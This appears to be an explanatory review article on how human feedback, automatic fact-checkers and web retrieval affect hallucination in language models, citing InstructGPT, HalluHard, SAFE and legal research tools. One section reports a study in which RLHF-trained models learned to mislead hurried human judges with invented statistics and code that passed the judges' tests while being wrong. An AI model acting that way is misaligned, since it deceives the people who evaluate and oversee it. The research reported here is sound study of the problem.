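Baichuan attributes the improvement to the model staying within what it knows, not to its gaining new knowledge. As evidence, it compared the model's claims with what the model appeared to believe internally. The two agreed for 44.9% of the refuted claims that remained after training, a higher share than before. Baichuan calls the remaining errors "predominantly *honest errors*", meaning mistaken beliefs that the model reported faithfully, but 44.9% is less than half.

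OpenAI has published less about its recent training than it did in its GPT-4 report, which described the correction procedure for source-based tasks step by step. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains only that reinforcement learning teaches its reasoning models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. It doesn't mention a reward for factual accuracy, so it's unclear whether OpenAI used one.

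## Is human feedback a better source of truth?

The best argument for involving people in training is that they can sometimes find out things that aren't yet in any text a model can read. For example, a grader that relies on documents can't catch an invented birthday for Adam Kalai if no document it can read gives the real one, but a person could ask him or write to a registry office.

People may also notice errors that models share, because people's misconceptions are not always the same as a model's. Language models learn from much the same text, so a grading model may have the same misconception as the model it grades.

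Someone also has to decide when a guess is acceptable. In the threshold rule, a model can estimate p, its chance of being right, but setting the threshold t requires a judgement about consequences. If a model estimates that it has a 70% chance of being right about a drug dose, whether that is enough depends on what happens to the patient if it's wrong.

Schulman, who argued that imitating better-informed writers teaches a model to make things up, saw human feedback as part of the solution. In a 2023 talk, he said that example answers can show a model how to express doubt but not when, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Feedback on the model's own answers could teach it when to express doubt.

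### What a perfect judge would make possible

Suppose a model learns to write from a mixture of poems by four-year-olds and articles from a mathematics journal. With no examples of bad articles, it may produce papers that have the journal's style but no valid proofs. This example comes from Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, who prove that a learner can avoid the problem if it can ask an outside judge whether particular statements are invalid. Their procedure has three steps:

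1. The learner picks the model that best fits the true examples, excluding any model that could generate a statement the judge has already rejected.
2. That model writes a batch of statements, and the judge checks each one.
3. If the judge accepts them all, the learner stops. Otherwise it adds the rejected statements to its list and starts again.

If no model passes within a set number of rounds, the learner picks one of the earlier models at random. It keeps that model's statements only if some later model could also have produced them, and replaces anything else with a known valid statement. The later models had to avoid a longer list of rejected statements, so few false statements pass this filter.

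The number of questions for the judge grows in proportion to

M²/(ε₁²ε₂) × log|Q|.

Here |Q| is the number of candidate models, ε₂ is the share of the learner's output that may be invalid, and M is the maximum penalty for failing to cover a text. ε₁ is how much worse the learner may be at covering real text than the best candidate that never produces invalid output. Reducing the permitted share of invalid output from 1% to 0.1% therefore requires ten times as many questions.

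This number is reasonable by the standards of learning theory because it doesn't grow exponentially, but it can still be enormous. For a model with a billion parameters stored in 16 bits each, log|Q| is about 11 billion. If M/ε₁ is 10 and ε₂ is 1%, the formula gives roughly 100 trillion questions, ignoring constant factors. Real training needs far fewer, but the theorem doesn't show that a team of people could provide enough feedback.

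Computation is a further obstacle. Hanneke and colleagues assume that the learner can solve the fitting problem in the first step, which may be infeasible for realistic models. If the best candidate is allowed a few errors, their method has to consider every candidate in the family. Kalai and colleagues describe the approach as efficient in data but not in computation.

The theorem also assumes that the judge is always right, but the judge need not be a person. Hanneke and colleagues suggest crowdworkers for judging sentences. For mathematical formulas, they suggest the typesetting program LaTeX, which rejects code with mismatched brackets.

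### What human feedback did for InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was an early test with human judges. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers they wrote to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned GPT-3 to score well with the reward model.

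The contractors also judged how often the models made up information in source-based tasks, and OpenAI tested the models on TruthfulQA, the closed-book test of common misconceptions. The table gives the results from OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Lower is better in the first column and higher is better in the second.

| Model | Hallucination, source-based tasks | TruthfulQA score |
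|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 22.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| InstructGPT (with feedback) | 17.2% | 41.3% |

The InstructGPT paper puts the model's rate of made-up information at 21%, about half of GPT-3's. But OpenAI's figures show that the supervised version, trained by imitation, had a lower rate, and training on human rankings then more than doubled it. On TruthfulQA, however, all of the improvement over GPT-3 came from human feedback.

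These results fit the earlier experiments on unfamiliar facts, since imitation helped only where the prompt contained the facts that the human writer used.

It's less clear why feedback made the source-based results worse. One possible reason is that Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training and asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. A summary with an invented detail can look more helpful than one without it.

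Training on human feedback did make models somewhat more cautious. When a TruthfulQA prompt instructed them to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, the feedback-trained models tended to give true but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more likely to assert something false.

The rankings could not have taught the model many facts. There are 362,880 (9!) ways to rank nine answers, so one ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. Even if every prompt had nine answers, 33,000 rankings would carry about 610,000 bits, enough to specify around 72,000 birthdays if they conveyed nothing else. But the contractors were also judging tone, relevance and much more. OpenAI described the training as mainly unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining.

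### Raters miss errors in confident answers

People can check whether an answer is true, but checking takes time, and a rater who skips it may judge the answer by how it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers.

In the first experiment, one group of crowdworkers marked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, and another group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered it much less. Training a model on such ratings would therefore encourage guessing over abstaining, much as right-or-wrong grading would. However, the experiment didn't include questions about obscure facts, where raters might be more forgiving of "I don't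 know".

In the second experiment, the researchers instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, without showing these instructions to the crowdworkers. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The table shows the percentage of outputs in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Source misstated: crowdworkers | Source misstated: researchers |
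|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Be authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Be cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |

The authoritative answers had the most errors of both kinds and the cautious answers had the fewest, but the crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the reverse order. The cautious answers were probably more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

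The researchers knew what they were testing, and their judgements are only an estimate of the truth. But they found factual errors in authoritative answers eleven times as often as the crowdworkers did.

The instructions told the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Workers earned 60p for each pair of answers they checked, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour. If that figure holds for this task, a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, which leaves little time for research. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, better-motivated raters and combining several judgements. Combining judgements would help with careless mistakes, but not if most raters trust an answer because it sounds confident.

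### When training learns what people believe

If raters have a consistent weakness, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may train a model to exploit it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it.

In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. The researchers rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

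The researchers then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python. For each task, they judged the model's answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. They had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer, and how often they misjudged an answer, right or wrong.

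| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Mistaken verdicts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, from simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, but human judges approved of them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they weren't trying less hard.

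The trained models persuaded judges partly by hallucinating. One supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and a judge cited them as a reason for agreeing. The original model also invented evidence, but this evidence was more often irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the judges' own tests despite being wrong.

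The problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actually being correct, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The correct answers used for this reward also came from people, and for the reading questions, from groups of three to five readers with no time limit.

The time limit matters because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which take most people around 15 minutes to read, so the experiment shows what happens when people approve answers they don't have time to check. It also used small models and only two tasks, neither of which was closed-book answering. But hurried judgement is common in practice, and Schulman had made a similar point in his talk, saying that feedback rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right".

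### Giving raters the evidence

One obvious way to improve human feedback is to make answers easier to check. In 2021, Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues described OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and collected quotations while answering. Raters saw these quotations beside the answers they compared, so they could judge whether a claim had support without researching it themselves. They preferred the best model's answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time, and to top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

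DeepMind's GopherCite (Jacob Menick and colleagues, 2022) also gave quotations with its answers, and raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. Its answers met both standards on 80% of a set of factual questions from Google users and 67% of questions asking for longer explanations. The system could decline to answer when a reward model trained on the raters' preferences gave its best answer a low score. When it declined the third of questions with the lowest scores, the figures rose to 90% and 80%, which suggests that human feedback helped it choose when to abstain.

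Quotations let raters check an answer against a source instead of relying on memory, which is easier for people just as it is for models. But they don't show that the source is right. If a web page gives the wrong birthplace for the chemist, an answer that quotes it passes the test. The model also chooses the quotations, and Nakano and colleagues warn that a more capable model might select sources that people find convincing and leave out opposing evidence. Raters would then need to search for evidence themselves, which the quotations were meant to spare them.

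### Critiques written by a model

A second model can also help by pointing out possible mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT to review code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them, so the locations of these errors were known. Raters then compared critiques, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model to write the kind the raters preferred.

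Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human reviewers' critiques 63% of the time when the code contained naturally occurring model errors. CriticGPT also found errors in hundreds of ChatGPT training examples that human raters had marked as flawless, most of which did not involve code.

But CriticGPT also invented bugs, which can lead a rater to mark a correct answer as wrong. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones. They therefore helped mostly by rejecting invented bugs, not by finding errors unaided.

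A critic's claims are easier to check in code, because a rater can run the program to see whether a reported bug is real. If a critic claims that a chemist was born in 1923 and not 1921, the rater still needs a source. Researchers also need to test whether this kind of assistance helps raters catch errors that training has made persuasive, and Wen and colleagues note that most studies of it haven't done so.

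### People and models as fact-checkers

Jerry Wei and colleagues compared SAFE, their web-search checker, with crowdworkers who had labelled about 16,000 claims from biographies for the FActScore study. SAFE agreed with the crowdworkers on 72% of the claims. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements, using the whole internet, and found that SAFE was right in 76 and the crowdworkers in 19. SAFE cost about $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the crowdworkers.

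If those 100 claims were typical of the disagreements, the crowdworkers disagreed with SAFE and were wrong on about 23% of all the claims, while SAFE disagreed with them and was wrong on about 7%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the crowdworkers had checked claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could search anywhere. It also leaves out claims on which the crowdworkers and SAFE made the same mistake.

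Later evidence also gives little reason to prefer routine human checking. In the 2025 television study, a model trained on answers corrected by a researcher did no better than one trained on answers corrected by GPT-4o. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), Wooseok Seo and colleagues found that about 16% of the examples they examined from 14 fact-checking benchmarks were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, enough to change which models ranked highest. A model that disagrees with a reference label is therefore not always wrong.

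However, the SAFE study still relied on a person to settle the disagreements, and that person had more time and better sources than the crowdworkers. Cheap human labels and careful human judgement differ so much in quality that comparing people with models makes little sense without saying how long the people had and what they could look up.

### Does the outside source have to be a person?

A model needs an outside source of truth for facts it lacks, although it can learn to abstain on some questions from disagreement among its own answers. Arguments for human feedback often add that this source must be a person who judges the model's answers, but the evidence doesn't support this. Compilers, calculations and birth registers can also supply information that the model doesn't have. Kalai and colleagues list both human and AI feedback among the methods that have reduced hallucination. For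 GPT-4, OpenAI used the model itself to address errors in source-based tasks and people's reports to address errors about other facts.

Systems that seem automatic still depend on people for much of the work, which is done earlier. Volunteers wrote the Wikipedia pages that FActScore uses, and medical experts wrote the clinical guidelines behind Baichuan's reward. The detectors in *Hallucination Self-Play* started from errors that people had labelled. Binary RAR used no human raters during training, but real users wrote its prompts, and people recorded or wrote the reference answers for its short-answer tests. In TruthRL, the researchers chose how much an abstention should be worth.

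Developers could use the money they spend on ratings to pay people to find and publish facts instead. A rater's hurried verdict helps with only one answer and may reward a confident mistake. If the same person spent an afternoon finding a chemist's birthday in a parish archive and published it with a copy of the entry, an automatic grader could check any number of answers against that record, and a model could look it up.

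## How much does looking things up while answering help?

Once the chemist's birthday is on record, a model doesn't need to have learned it. A system can find the record when a user asks and put it in the prompt, which turns closed-book answering into a source-based task. Retrieval at answer time has four basic steps:

1. The system turns the user's question into a search query.
2. A search engine returns passages that match the query's words or meaning.
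3. The system adds the passages to the prompt.
4. The model writes an answer from the passages and cites the one that supports each claim.

In newer systems, called search agents, the model reads the results of each search and decides what to search for next, sometimes dozens of times.

Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so without the register the model goes back to guessing birthdays. If an archivist corrects an entry, the model can use the new date in its next answer without any training. A retrieved passage also supplies the whole fact at once, whereas a grader's verdict conveys only a little of what the grader's documents contain. Retrieval also avoids the risk that comes with training a model to state unfamiliar facts.

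However, it has the same limit as any other source. If the register covers 150 of the 200 birthdays the model hasn't learned, the system still has to handle the other 50.

### Errors with the passage and errors without it

Suppose the search finds the right passage for a share r of the claims in an answer. Let e₁ be the error rate on claims for which the model has the passage, and e₀ the error rate on the rest. The overall error rate is

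r·e₁ + (1 − r)·e₀.

With r = 0.8, e₁ = 0.1 and e₀ = 0.6, this gives 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20. A model that would get 60% of its claims wrong without any passages now gets 20% wrong. Failed searches affect a fifth of the claims but account for 60% of the remaining errors. The table shows the effect of different improvements, with every figure given as a share of the claims in the original answer.

| Change | Errors with the passage | Errors without it | Total |
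|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| Search finds 90% of passages | 9% | 6% | 15% |
| Model never misreads a passage | 0% | 12% | 12% |
| Model leaves out three quarters of the claims it found no passage for | 8% | 3% | 11% |

Leaving claims out does slightly better here than perfect reading, though it also loses any of those claims that are true. Which does better depends on how good the search is. Once the search finds the right passage for more than six claims in seven, misreading causes most of the errors.

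A failed search can leave a model worse off than no search, so its closed-book error rate isn't a reliable value for e₀. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes an experiment in which researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu tested models on BrowseComp, a set of questions that should require many steps of browsing. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% correctly from memory. The researchers then gave the models a working search tool but removed from its index every document that supported an answer. MiniMax's score fell to 8.0%, Kimi-K2.6's fell from 25.5% to 2.3%, and every other model they tested this way also did worse than with no tools.

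That would put e₀ in the formula at up to 92% for MiniMax, compared with at most 55.5% closed-book. These are upper limits because the scores count only right answers, so a model that found no support and declined to answer would lose points without hallucinating, though for many users declining would be the better response.

### Short questions with well-documented answers

Search works very well when a question has one short answer that many web pages give. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. About 3% of the test's reference answers are probably wrong, so it can measure almost no further improvement.

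Search also narrows the gaps between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports the first results from Google DeepMind's FACTS suite. On the closed-book test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6%, GPT-5 scored 55.8% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%. On the search test, they scored 73.2%, 77.7% and 83.8%. The two tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores isn't the exact benefit of search. But a model that recalls much less than other models can apparently make up most of the difference by looking things up.

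### A harder test, with citations checked

Fan and colleagues designed their benchmark, HalluHard, to be harder to solve with search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research-paper questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

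For the first three fields, an automatic judge extracts claims with their citations. It searches the web for each cited source, opens the full text where it can, including PDFs, and checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge instead looks for invented packages, imports and functions, and a single one fails the whole response.

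To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions from each of the first three fields and sampled five claims per answer. They used all 200 programming questions. The table gives hallucination rates for the two models they tested both with and without web search.

| Model | Web search | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
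| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | No | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | Yes | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. Most of the benefit came in research and medicine, where both models did worst without it. With search, GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions and Claude's on programming rose slightly, but the increases were small enough that they could be due to chance.

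A true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination here, so a 60% rate without search doesn't mean that 60% of the statements were false. A model without search has to cite from memory, which is much harder than getting the fact right, so some of the improvement from search is in citing and not in accuracy. The judge scores only claims that have a citation, so it misses invented details without one. These models date from late 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to the newest ones.

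### Real sources that don't support the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the results of the two checks separately. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Web search | Source fails the check | Claim not supported | Not supported, where the source is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% | ≈74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% | ≈24% |
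| GPT-5.2 with thinking | No | 28.1% | 73.8% | ≈66% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% | ≈49% |

With search, Claude and GPT-5.2 nearly stopped inventing papers. But the real papers Claude cited didn't support its claims about a quarter of the time, and those GPT-5.2 cited didn't about half the time. Search hardly reduced this kind of error for GPT-5.2. About 47% of all its claims cited a real paper that didn't support them without search, and about 46% did with it.

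Here, finding a relevant source is the easier part, whereas in the worked example failed searches caused most of the errors. The comparison is loose, because a model can find the right paper without seeing the right passage, and this seems to have happened often. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links their search returned. A model may then have only a title and a summary to go on, and it fills in the rest.

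Claude's lower rate may also partly reflect simpler sources rather than more careful reading. Claude cited encyclopedic pages much more often, while GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers, which are harder to open and quote correctly.

The automatic judge also makes mistakes, mostly when checking whether a source supports a claim. On about 120 claims labelled by two postgraduate students, it matched their agreed verdict 97.0% of the time on whether the source was real and 87.9% on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on this second check. SAFE, which reads only the snippets that a search engine returns, matched their verdict on 81.8%. The judge's error rate of around 12% is too small to account for GPT-5.2's 51.6%, but it makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

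### Tests of finished products

HalluHard gives models the standard search tools that their developers sell to programmers. Companies also build retrieval products for particular professions, and these search their own document collections. Some of HalluHard's legal questions come from a study of such products by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). In 2024, the researchers put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search large collections of cases and statutes. LexisNexis had advertised its linked legal citations as free of hallucinations.

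Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. By this standard, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of questions, Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool on 33%, and GPT-4 without retrieval on 43%. As in HalluHard, an answer that links to a real case can still be wrong, because the case may not say what the answer claims.

A third product, Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on 17% of the questions, but it gave incomplete answers or none to more than 60% of them. It must therefore have hallucinated on at least two in five of the rest.

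*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested four consumer AI assistants on questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found major accuracy problems in 20% of them and serious problems with sources in 31%. The study did not test the assistants without search, so it doesn't show how much retrieval contributed.

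### Why errors survive a search

Looking things up can still produce a wrong answer when the source is out of date. The collections behind the legal tools include overruled cases, and one tool presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current law, although the US Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The tool accurately reported a genuine passage, and only another document could have shown that the test no longer applied.

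Pages on the open web also contradict each other or repeat a popular mistake. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which a search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. On the hardest set, models that don't reason before answering, such as GPT-4.1, got almost nothing right. The researchers chose these questions because such models fail on them, so the score shows that bad search results can make a model fail, but not how often users encounter such results.

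In other cases the right passage is in the prompt and the model doesn't use it. The study that removed documents from the search index also examined how agents search when the evidence is available. According to The Decoder, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than anything it had found, and that share grew as the search went on. When relevant evidence did turn up, the four models analyzed used it 24.7% to 32.2% of the time.

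An agent that starts with a guess tends to search for evidence that supports it. If it guesses that the chemist was born in Vienna, it may search for her name and "Vienna" and never see the page that mentions Graz. This also means that some answers that seem to come from searching were actually recalled from training. The researchers therefore wrote 335 new questions that each depend on at least one obscure fact from the previous 90 days, because the models were unlikely to have learned those answers in training.

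Earlier turns in a conversation can mislead a model much like a bad web page can. The prompt includes the model's previous answers, and an invented reference in them looks like any other text. In HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in the fields that required citations. They fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

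Finally, many claims are never looked up. A system usually searches for what the user asked, but the errors may be in details the model adds while writing. Checking every detail takes a lot of work. The two students needed around ten hours to check their 120 claims from only ten answers. HalluHard's judge may search up to five times for one claim and collect five possible sources each time, so a 30-claim answer could require 150 searches.

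Searching is cheap, at about $0.11 for ten answers, but the model also has to read the results, which adds to the cost and the user's wait. A developer can have the system check only the claims that look doubtful, using a signal such as a probe's output or disagreement between repeated answers. This saves most of the work but misses any false claim that the model makes with confidence.

### Deciding when to search

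The threshold rule from the closed-book tests can be extended to cover searching. At t = 0.5, where a wrong answer loses 1 point, a model with a probability p of being right from memory expects 2p − 1 points if it answers straight away. If it searches, it finds the right passage 80% of the time and then answers with 90% accuracy. Otherwise it abstains. Its expected score is

0.8 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.64,

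minus whatever the search costs. With a cost of 0.1 points, searching is better unless 2p − 1 exceeds 0.54, so the model should answer from memory only if p is above 77%.

When t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an answer from a passage is worth 0.9 − 9 × 0.1 = 0. Even after a successful search, answering is then no better than saying "I don't know", because the model misreads one passage in ten. In a high-stakes field like medicine, accurate reading may therefore matter more than the search engine.

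Following the rule also requires a usable estimate of p, and models seem to lack one for obscure subjects, where they need it most. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about fictitious paintings and papers, among other invented things, and about real but obscure ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models often abstained on the fictitious items but tended to give wrong answers about the obscure ones.

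Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure painting leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to make a guess seem worthwhile, while a fictitious one leaves none. A model that searched only when a name was completely unfamiliar would therefore look up the fictitious painting and guess about the obscure one. Reasoning before answering can change this tendency. It made GPT-5.2 abstain much more often on obscure items, but it made DeepSeek's model abstain less often.

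### What training adds to retrieval

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to search better. In *Search-R1* (2025), Bowen Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write search queries as it reasoned. After each query, the system inserted passages from Wikipedia and the model continued. The reward depended only on whether the final answer matched a reference answer. The training algorithm skipped the inserted passages, so the model learned to use them rather than reproduce them.

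The trained model answered about 43% of questions correctly, averaged over seven sets of questions, compared with about 30% for the same model with ordinary retrieval. Searching again after reading the first results helps most with questions that need several facts, such as where the founder of a company was born. In the formula, this kind of training raises r and may also lower e₁.

But although the model can use a search engine, its reward depends only on whether its answer is right. Searches aren't penalized, so the model has no reason to skip unnecessary ones. The reward also encourages the model to guess when a search fails. Fan and colleagues cite Song and colleagues (2025), who warn that reinforcement learning can make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions.

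TruthRL's penalty for wrong answers provides the missing incentive. Its results for Llama-3.1-8B also let us compare retrieval with training on the same questions. Adding documents to the untrained model's prompt increased right answers by about 9 per 100 questions but reduced wrong answers by only 1, because the model abstained half as often. The documents seem to have made the model more likely to answer, even when they didn't contain the information it needed.

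By contrast, training without documents mainly replaced wrong answers with abstentions. Using both training and documents worked best. Compared with training alone, the combination gave 18 more right answers per 100 questions, but also 3 more wrong ones. Compared with documents alone, it gave 24 fewer wrong answers per 100 and 8 more right ones.
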